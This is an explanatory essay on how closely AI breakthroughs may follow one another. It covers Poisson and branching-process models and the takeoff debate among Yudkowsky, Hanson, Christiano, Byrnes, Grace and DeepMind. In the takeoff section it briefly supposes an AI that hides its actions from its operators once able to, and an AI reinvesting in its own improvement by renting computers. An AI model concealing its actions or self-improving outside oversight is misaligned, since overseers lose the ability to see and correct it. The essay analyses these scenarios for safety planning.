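# Clusters of AI breakthroughs and the time they leave for safety measures

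## What counts as a cluster of breakthroughs

A breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advance that makes something possible for the first time or moves a measure of performance far beyond its trend. It can require new safety measures, such as a test for a danger that earlier models did not pose or a repair to software that has become easy to attack. These measures take time to develop, so the spacing of breakthroughs matters as well as their size. If several arrive within weeks or months, there may not be enough time between them to prepare safety measures.

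AI breakthroughs count as a cluster when the gap between them is shorter than the response time. The *gap* is the time from one breakthrough to the next. The *response time* is the time from a breakthrough until the safety measures it requires are working. In a cluster, people are still dealing with one breakthrough when the next arrives.

Cryptography offers a possible example. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack, found with its model Claude, on a newer kind of encryption based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin, who reported the announcement in *Feds* (2026), could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research or something else, so the week may have brought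 two sets of findings or only one. Replacing encryption takes years, even when standards for the replacement already exist. For one such change, a presidential order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", which leaves some time to migrate. Eight technology companies still backed the government's call to migrate "as soon as possible" in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Sabin and Olson's *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (2026) describes the private briefings that came before the statement. One discovery can also weaken the remedy for another. Some of the replacement standards rest on lattices, and Anthropic said that its own result lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices, though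 it has no practical consequences for today's systems.

A response to a breakthrough can start before the public has access to it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, partner organisations were already using the model to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

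It is also easy to count the response time as over before a safety measure is working. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and before then it may even show an attacker where to look.

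### A jump, a steep rise and a short gap

People discussing sudden progress often conflate a large jump on one measure, a fast but continuous rise, and a short gap between separate breakthroughs, though each can happen without the others.

The jump is called a *discontinuity*, and its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

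By this method, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. The figure depends heavily on the expected curve, since the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. The jump was also isolated, as shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the ship on many measures.

The best-known case in AI of a steep rise without a jump is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the time horizon rose smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. That is about ten doublings in six years, or roughly a thousandfold rise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential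 curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

Breakthroughs can come close together even when no common measure applies to them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers and to separate major classes in algebraic complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. These results answer separate questions, so they can't form a jump or a slope on a single scale, even if a steep rise in the models' ability led to both.

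The textbook section *Takeoff* makes part of this distinction by treating speed and continuity as separate properties, since fast progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can contain surprises. Neither property determines how much time passes between breakthroughs. A breakthrough also need not be a notable discontinuity. AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made important progress in image recognition, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on only two years of data.

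Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are a more recent case. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the first reasoning model to lead the index, o1-mini, scored only 6.6 points above the previous leader, which was released three months earlier. At 6 points a year, that is a discontinuity of a little under one year. Reasoning models changed the rate of progress far more than they changed the score at first, so someone looking only for jumps would have missed the change.

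### Advances in AI and results produced with AI

Counting breakthroughs requires distinguishing advances in AI itself, such as a new training method or a stronger model, from results that people produce with AI, such as a proof or an attack on a cryptographic code. One stronger model can yield dozens of results in a month, so a cluster of results may reflect only a single advance in AI. Each result may still need its own response, such as replacing a code that has been broken.

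Results can also reveal an advance that outsiders have not seen. Companies use strong models privately before releasing them, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, and it is hard to measure such models with public tests. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When models become too capable for the tests, some of the best remaining evidence is a solution to a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades. It shows the minimum that at least one model can do, with whatever human help it had.

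The date of a result is poor evidence of when the advance happened. A model may have had the necessary ability for months before somebody gave it the right problem. Several results in one week may mean only that several people tried that week.

### How many close pairs chance produces

People readily see patterns in random events. Londoners in the Second World War had theories about which districts the German flying bombs were aimed at, but in 1946 the statistician R. D. Clarke showed that the hits closely fitted a random distribution. People can make the same mistake about the dates of AI breakthroughs.

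The standard for comparison is a *Poisson process*, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ (lambda) events a year, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt), so the chance that the next event comes within that period is 1 − e^(−λt). With an average of one breakthrough a year and a response time of three months, the chance that the next breakthrough arrives before the safety measures work is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%.

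Close pairs become likely over a longer record. Any one gap has a 92% chance of being longer than a month, but the chance that ten gaps are all longer than a month is only 43%, so 57% of such records contain at least one gap of a month or less. Similarly, if a decade is divided into forty quarters, there is a 66% chance that some quarter contains two or more breakthroughs, but only an 8% chance that some quarter contains three or more. A close pair is therefore hardly evidence of anything, while a close triple starts to be, provided that the average rate really was one a year.

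That proviso is important, because a higher rate shortens the gaps without any clustering:

| Next breakthrough arrives within | Average of one a year | Average of four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 28% |
| 3 months | 22% | 63% |
| 6 months | 39% | 86% |
| 12 months | 63% | 98% |

A *cluster* is a group of breakthroughs that come closer together than they would if they arrived independently at the same average rate. Even without a cluster, safety measures can come too late if breakthroughs are frequent.

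The usual sign of clustering is *overdispersion*, which means that the counts per period vary more than they would in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean. If ten breakthroughs fall in ten years, with five in each of two years and none in the other eight, the mean is one a year and the variance is four, so the counts are heavily overdispersed. Overdispersion does not identify a cause, because a rate that simply rises over the years also produces it. Choosing the list of breakthroughs after noticing a busy month also makes the clustering look stronger than it is.

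*Frontier records*, results that beat every earlier result on the same task, need a different baseline. If all attempts draw on the same spread of ability and luck, each attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, and records become rarer as the number of attempts increases. After n attempts, the chance that the next w attempts bring no new record is n/(n + w). After 100 attempts, this chance is 50% for the next 100 and 10% for the next 900, so very long waits between records are normal even when only chance is at work. *On the records* (2017) notes that in many fields, records instead become more frequent over time.

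*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) measures the gaps between records by the number of attempts. It finds short bursts of records between long periods of stasis in nine systems, including superconducting materials, AI benchmarks and Formula 1. The pattern is real, but long waits alone do not rule out chance. A gap in attempts also does not translate directly into time for safety work, because the same number of attempts takes half as long if researchers or AI agents make twice as many a month.

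### Chance, a cascade or a shared cause

There are three possible explanations for breakthroughs that arrive close together. One is chance. Another is a *cascade*, in which one breakthrough makes the next ones easier. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) models this mathematically, with innovations that interact and set off further innovations in a network that grows like a family tree.

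The remaining candidate is a *shared cause*, something that makes several breakthroughs possible at once without any of them causing another. *On the records* mentions new technology, training and doping as sources of bursts in sport, along with exceptional people such as the pole vaulter Sergey Bubka, who set 19 records in ten years. In AI, the shared cause could be a stronger model or what *Takeoff* calls an overhang, a stock of computing hardware or data that lies unused until somebody writes the software to exploit it.

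These explanations predict different evidence. Chance is enough to explain a burst if the number of breakthroughs per period, counted from a list fixed in advance, varies no more than a Poisson process with the same average rate allows. In a cascade, later breakthroughs should use earlier ones and follow them sooner than breakthroughs in comparable fields that could not use them. If the breakthroughs share a cause, they all follow the arrival of the same model, method or supply of computing power, but do not use one another. An actual burst can mix all three.

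Some forecasters expect cascades, in which one breakthrough makes the next ones easy, so they think safety measures must exist before the first. Others expect progress to stay gradual even when it is fast. Their position is close to that of AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which finds no convincing argument that the chance of a large jump in AI is higher than the very low base rate for all technologies. Still others expect bursts of breakthroughs that share a cause, such as a stronger model, and end once people have solved the problems it made solvable.

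## The view that one breakthrough makes the next ones easy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case for cascades in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that steady effort can still produce sudden progress and described three ways this happens.

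### Cascades, cycles and insight

In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming kept people in one place and gave them regular harvests, which made regular trade possible. Trade led to records of debts, and those led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, so some people could spend their lives thinking about one subject. Yudkowsky suspects that these consequences contributed more to the growth of knowledge than the hundredfold rise in population. Each discovery made the next one easy to find, so people didn't have to become smarter or search harder.

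The example also shows how slow a cascade can be, since several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first writing. Cascades are much easier to trace afterwards than to foresee, and Yudkowsky conceded that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

A *cycle* is a very regular cascade, in which the same step repeats because its output becomes its input. Someone who uses a potato and an hour's work to make a clock worth two potatoes can trade the clock for potatoes and make more clocks. This kind of growth is regular enough for economists to measure.

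An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They keep evolving special cases until general addition would no longer give them any advantage. A person who understands addition doesn't need to learn these cases separately, and calculus similarly simplified a huge set of problems.

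When an insight sets off a cluster of breakthroughs, many problems become solvable at once, and people can solve them in any order. On the way from farming to writing, by contrast, each step had to wait for the one before it. To someone who counts only the solutions, the breakthroughs that follow an insight appear to have a shared cause. The cluster is a cascade only because the insight is itself one of the breakthroughs.

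### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky's main example of a cycle is the first nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. While *k* was below 1, each pull on the rod raised the neutron level for a few minutes before it levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. *k* was now only 1.0006, but the level doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings raised it about 16,000 times.

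*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that the reaction's speed depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

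The reactor shows that a tiny, smooth change in a cause can have a drastic effect. With a k of 0.9994 the reaction settles at a steady level, while with a k of 1.0006 it grows without end. The reactor also shows that the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between steps as well as on how many steps each one sets off.

The reactor does not show that ideas multiply at a similar rate. Fermi could calculate in advance that the pile would reach a k of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers because one uranium atom splits much like another, but each discovery happens only once. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that nobody can repeat Newton's invention of calculus to get a calculus twice as powerful, and that a programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code. Yudkowsky therefore did not expect a self-improving AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate, though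 he thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average.

A reader who commented on the 2008 post argued that the Fermi example counted against Yudkowsky, because Fermi had a precise model for predicting when something dramatic would happen and Yudkowsky had no such model of ideas. I think the reader was right, and Yudkowsky partly accepted the point in his later paper. He wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, and that current knowledge of AI would not support predictions as exact as Fermi's.

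### How large a cascade grows

The *branching number*, n, is the average number of further breakthroughs that one breakthrough directly sets off. The first breakthrough leads to n others on average, those lead to n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the average size of the whole cluster, including the first breakthrough, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

The next table gives this average for several branching numbers, along with the share of clusters that end with their first member. That share is e^(−n) if the number of direct follow-ons has a Poisson distribution.

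| Branching number | Average size of a cluster | Clusters with only one member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

A small change in the branching number n matters most when n is already close to 1. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.55 barely changes the average cascade size, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. At 1 the average is infinite. A given cascade can still stop early, and even at 1.1 about 82% of cascades die out by chance.

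Yudkowsky gives an optimising compiler as an example of a cascade that dies out. Such a compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can also run it on itself. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and it uses the saved time to find more improvements of the same kind. The next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that is 24.8% faster. The gains level off at 25%, because 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25.

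The same formula describes Fermi's pile before it went critical, when a steady trickle of stray neutrons kept setting off short chain reactions. Breakthroughs could work in the same way. If one breakthrough a year arrives independently and the branching number is 0.8, there will be five a year on average, four of them follow-ons. Five independent breakthroughs a year would give the same average but arrive more evenly.

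The time between breakthroughs depends on how quickly follow-ons arrive as well as on the branching number. If there is one independent breakthrough a year on average and safety measures take three months, the chance that the next breakthrough arrives before the measures are ready is 22%. If the first breakthrough also sets off an average of 0.8 others, the chance rises to about 64% when these take a month on average to arrive, but only to about 29% when they take two years. (Both figures assume that a follow-on is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long people have already waited for it.) A cascade leaves little time for safety work only if the follow-ons are both numerous and quick.

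The branching number for AI is hard to estimate. Yudkowsky noted that economists seldom measure how many discoveries it takes to produce another, because discoveries differ so much. The number can also change over time, exceeding 1 in a newly opened field and falling as people make the easy follow-up discoveries, so a cascade may grow explosively for a while and then end.

### The argument from human evolution

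Yudkowsky's most important evidence for cascades in intelligence is the origin of humans. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and, by his 2008 figure, still share 95% of their genetic material. Natural selection did not speed up or change its basic method in that time. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. He infers that a series of improvements separated the two, rather than a single one, that each improvement made the next more likely, and that the series never started in the chimpanzee line.

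He guesses that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which favoured those who could outwit their rivals. In his words, "we fell up the stairs". He admits that the fossil record does not show the real order.

Yudkowsky later gave a better argument, based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the human body's total. Suppose evolution finds a more efficient way to wire the brain. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink, since a smaller one can now do the same work. But human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worth the energy it uses. This is fairly direct evidence that one improvement raised the value of another, although it does not show by how much.

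Yudkowsky also sees no sign that progress became harder during human evolution. By his rough figures, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. He acknowledges that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would explain the faster progress without any increase in returns. He also acknowledges that some of the gain may have come from crossing a one-time threshold, when language allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. But he suggests that humans may be barely past that threshold, since they still can't copy skills directly between minds.

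The main objection concerns what evolution was selecting for. According to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano first made it in 2018. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020), he argues that chimpanzees' survival does not depend mainly on making technology, doing science or passing on culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at these things. Evolution would not have made those changes because they hardly mattered for survival. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find such improvements along the way, and progress should be smoother.

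A commenter on Ngo's post defended the objection with the example of a student who works at physics for years, then takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's skill in algebra jumps suddenly, but there is no such jump in physics, which the student was trying to learn.

Ngo has two replies. The first is that culture may become useful abruptly, regardless of what evolution selects for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten people before it is lost, and at 95%, about twenty. (The formula is again 1/(1 − n), where n is now the chance of correct copying rather than the branching number.) A modest improvement in memory or social skill could therefore make culture far more valuable. Another commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill may have a sharp threshold, but if the thresholds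 differ, the total number of skills a species can pass on may still rise smoothly.

Ngo also doubts that developers will keep looking in the right places. They may overlook a simple and powerful change for years while computing power accumulates, then exploit it all at once. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people continually pursue every such change. But he moved only a little towards expecting a sudden rise, and he gave Christiano's explanation of the human case slightly more weight (45%) than the explanation that culture abruptly became useful (40%).

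Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain turned out to work across a huge range of unfamiliar tasks, including nuclear engineering. He argued that designs with this property therefore exist, and that AI developers could come across one. Pope goes further than Christiano in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and rejects human evolution as evidence for a sudden leap in AI.

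Yudkowsky's reply convinces me that some small changes have very wide effects. It gives much less support to the claim that AI developers will come across them suddenly, because developers test for usefulness at every stage and human evolution did not.

### Returns on cognitive investment

Humans have made all their discoveries with much the same brains. They invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the system that makes the next discovery. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much additional ability such a system would gain each time it reinvested in itself, and loosely labels the answer k.

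If k is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle". For example, if each additional unit of performance takes ten times as much work as the one before, a system that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains 3 units of performance. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the gain only to about 3.001. If k is slightly above 1, growth would be steady and exponential, like that of the world economy, a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and each round is short, the result is an "intelligence explosion".

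Yudkowsky expects the explosion, and argues that an AI would prefer improvements that bring quick gains, because it could use them sooner to make further improvements. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns only 0.1% in an hour. The hourly one grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the investor can keep reinvesting. So he expects an AI to begin with its own code and with computers it can rent, and to put off anything that requires a new chip factory. In the reactor analogy, the quick improvements are the immediate neutrons. The comparison with investments assumes that there will be another such improvement to find every hour, which is the point in dispute.

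The paper predicts that a self-improving system will either get stuck without outside help or break through into very fast growth, with only a narrow range in between. Yudkowsky remarked that the AI systems of 2013 were all stuck, as he expected. A long period in which AI systems steadily and significantly improved themselves, without getting stuck or growing very fast, would be evidence against this prediction.

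High returns would also favour whichever project gets ahead. If a project makes a basic improvement and does not share it, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. Outsiders might then see a cluster only after most of it had happened. Yudkowsky was very unsure how long the process would take, and allowed for anything from seconds to years.

### A new method found by a small group

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different case for sudden progress, one that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He expects somebody to discover a learning method far more efficient than the one behind large language models, the type of AI used in today's chatbots. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to describe the brain along with the rest of the body, so the brain's basic design can't be extremely complicated. That one design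 has let people do everything from farming to building rockets, with no redesign for each task.

He guesses that the new method could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and does not rule out that a single training run could produce the whole improvement. He expects the method itself to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years. Because so little time would remain after its first successes, he wants safety measures ready while the method still looks irrelevant.

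In its purest form, Yudkowsky's idea is that one discovery would make many more breakthroughs possible at once. The gaps between them would be tiny because none would have to wait for another.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier. He points to a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and argues that some problems stay unsolved for a long time even though their solutions are simple. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, and he argued that its difficulty did not mean a proof had to be intricate. Byrnes also expected language models to remain everyday research aids and never become autonomous researchers, but that part of his forecast looks much weaker now. A language model might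 well find the new method first, though Byrnes answers that the change would be just as abrupt if it did.

Another objection is that a new method would work well only after a long series of small improvements, which could take thousands of person-years and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replies that language models did not develop this way. He credits the Transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use, with a huge gain. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have together raised efficiency less than tenfold.

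Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering and only 5 from better learning methods, though he acknowledges that this breakdown is a guess.

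Experiments give him some support. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from those years in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the overall gain came from innovations whose benefit grows with computing power. A few large ideas seem to have mattered more than many small ones.

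But these results also make it harder to believe that a small group could succeed with very little computing power. If the best ideas help mainly at large scale, a group with one graphics card may not notice that it has found one. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The innovations that contributed most to this reduction worked best at scale.

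Byrnes thinks his new method would avoid this pattern because it would need neither huge computers nor huge collections of human text. He also says the history of language models is not very strong evidence either way, so his argument depends mostly on the brain. The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not how much work it takes to build one, or whether half-finished versions would be useful enough to give years of warning.

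### What this view predicts

If breakthroughs cause one another, delaying the first should delay the rest, whereas if they share a cause, the others would still arrive on schedule. A secret discovery would provide a good test if two laboratories had equally strong models and equal computing power, but only one knew about the discovery. If the discovery leads to the later breakthroughs, they should come from the laboratory that knows about it. If the model or the computing power is the cause, both laboratories should produce them.

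On this view, clusters should also vary widely in size. At a branching number of 0.8, 45% of the breakthroughs that start a cluster lead to no others, while the remaining clusters contain about eight breakthroughs on average. A record of mostly isolated breakthroughs would therefore be weak evidence against a large cascade later, especially if the branching number is rising. Such a cascade should give less warning than gradual progress.

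The gaps between breakthroughs are less decisive evidence. If the branching number stays above 1 and the delays do not grow, breakthroughs should come faster and faster within a cluster. If the number is below 1, the cascade fades. A burst with a shared cause also fades once people have solved the problems within reach, so fading alone would not show which of the two had happened.

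## The view that progress stays gradual even when it is fast

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, based his case on how innovation usually works. A technology improves through many small innovations, and a single big idea seldom accounts for much of the improvement. Firms also copy, buy and license one another's innovations, so whoever finds one gains only a small, brief lead. Hanson expected AI to develop the same way, as a large industry whose systems contain many parts and a lot of detailed knowledge. One insight would rarely make many other breakthroughs easy, because each would still need its own laborious work.

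Hanson thought gradual growth could be fast. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that his modelling of long-run economic growth, published in 2000, pointed to a possible explosion of growth towards the middle of this century. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI.

Later developments have weakened part of his case. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. A single model can now write code, translate and do mathematics, which fits poorly with the idea that each ability needs its own set of small innovations. Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist case with an argument that depends less on how AI systems work internally.

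### A slightly worse version comes first

People usually build a slightly worse version of something first, because it is easier. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. An AI slightly weaker than one that could transform the world would already change it a great deal, so the strongest systems should arrive after AI has been causing upheaval for some time.

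Much of the support for this argument comes from investors' incentives. Suppose a project could raise a certain sum to train a system powerful enough to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much, trained a weaker system and earned enormous profits for six months. Investors are unlikely to pass up such an opportunity.

The same reasoning suggests that jumps should happen in fields where few people are trying. The Wright brothers made several advances in quick succession when hardly anyone was working on powered flight. Christiano attributes the sudden progress of computer Go partly to a shift from very small projects to a large team at DeepMind. In 2021 he predicted that general AI would not repeat this pattern, because he expected investment to grow until it was limited mainly by the supply of skilled workers.

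He also made a testable forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. This view is usually called "slow takeoff", but it involves faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that early versions usually exist but often don't matter. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A small difference in technology can greatly change what a system can do, and a small difference in ability can change which actions are worthwhile for it. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, but it may lose that reason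 once it can hide all of them.

Yudkowsky added that regulation and bureaucracy would keep the weaker systems from having much effect on the economy. This is a good objection to measuring AI progress by world output, but it weakens Christiano's main argument less, since an AI company doesn't need permission to use a weaker system in its own research. These systems should have noticeable effects on that research, although outsiders may not see them.

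### Reasons to expect a jump near human level

Katja Grace of AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a large jump around the time AI reaches human level. She starts from AI Impacts' finding that jumps worth more than about ten years of progress are rare on measures people want to improve. Anyone who expects one from AGI therefore has to explain why AGI is different. Much like Christiano, she answers the argument from human evolution by saying that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at.

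Several of the arguments involve thresholds. Boats, for example, may improve steadily for centuries and then suddenly reach the next island. Grace replies with an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun might be a great leap in speed but too expensive to be a leap in value for money. AI Impacts offers nuclear weapons as a possible real case, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

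The gun example is less reassuring for safety than for economics. A weapon that nobody could build last year requires new precautions whether or not it is good value. Grace's reply gives a reason to think a sudden jump in profits is less likely, but what a system can do could still jump suddenly.

In a related argument, human ability is the threshold, because an AI slightly better than people could replace them everywhere. Grace answers that there is no single threshold, because people differ widely in skill and an AI will pass them at different times on different tasks.

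Copying is another supposed source of jumps. Developing an AI system takes great effort, but running thousands of copies takes little more, so the amount of intelligence in the world might leap once one good system exists. Grace points out that all software has this property. When a new audio player spreads to millions of computers, it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it seems unlikely to start one.

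Some people, including Byrnes, expect intelligence to rest on one simple algorithm. Grace notes that large jumps have been rare even though society has invented many simple things. She would find simplicity a compelling argument for a large jump if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to have caused jumps that historians missed.

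Grace's reply is weakest when a machine's skills are uneven. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive alone, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. She answers that people usually adopt a machine's better skills early, as drivers did with computer navigation. But she concedes that this doesn't always work, because a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely.

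Grace also considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. She argues that such loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate, though she said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change her mind. Later work has weakened this part of the review the most. Shah and colleagues, writing years later, cite several models that point to very fast growth and others that predict little acceleration, and they consider a runaway loop plausible enough to plan for.

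Nearly all of these replies depend on jumps being rare in other technologies. If AI turns out to have already had several large jumps on measures that people were trying to improve, the low starting estimate would no longer be justified, and most of the replies would be weaker. Grace acknowledged, when discussing DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, that one substantial jump of that kind would make her consider others more likely.

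### Why bottlenecks smooth out progress

DeepMind's plan relies on what it calls *approximate continuity*, the expectation that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues argue that a heavily funded field splits into many smaller problems, and that because of how these combine, a leap on one seldom produces a leap overall.

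Sometimes a system's components are *complements*, meaning that the system needs all of them to work. In the extreme case, output equals the weakest of five components. The table shows what happens when one component becomes ten times better.

| Levels of the five components | Improvement | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 20, 30 | 20 becomes 200 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 12, 14, 20, 30 | 10 becomes 100 | 10 | 12 |
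| 10, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10 becomes 100 | 10 | 100 |

In the first row, a very large advance does not raise output. In the second, researchers improve the weakest component, but output rises only 20% because the next-weakest component now limits it. To raise output to 100, they would have to improve all five components.

Other problems are *substitutes*, so progress on any of them adds to the total. Suppose five lines of research each contribute 10 units a year, give or take 5. If their successes are independent, the total is 50 units, give or take about 11. The uncertainty is half of the expected progress for one line, but less than a quarter for all five together. Shah and colleagues claim only that the successes are partly independent. This caution is justified, because a stronger model could speed up all five lines at once. Their good years would then coincide, and the total could vary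 by as much as 25 units.

The table's last row illustrates the main reply to the bottleneck argument. When four components are already far ahead, improving the last one lets the system benefit from all of them at once, so a tenfold improvement in that component makes the whole system ten times better. Powered flight was something like this, since it required suitable wings, a light engine and a means of control together.

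Whether AI resembles the second row or the last depends on how far apart the components' levels are. Researchers have a strong reason to work on the weakest component, because improving the others doesn't help, and this tends to keep the levels close. The levels can still spread apart when nobody knows how to improve the weakest component, or when the others keep improving for unrelated reasons. An AI agent might have excellent knowledge and quick reactions for years and still be unable to carry out a long plan. Solving that problem could make it good at many jobs in the same month.

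Shah and colleagues consider thresholds of this sort the most convincing argument against their position, such as the possibility that a certain level of coherent reasoning unlocks very different abilities all at once. They reply with the example of *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its performance improves smoothly with model size, but it only helps models above a certain size because smaller ones do better answering directly. Someone who had tested it on those smaller models could have seen it catching up with direct answers.

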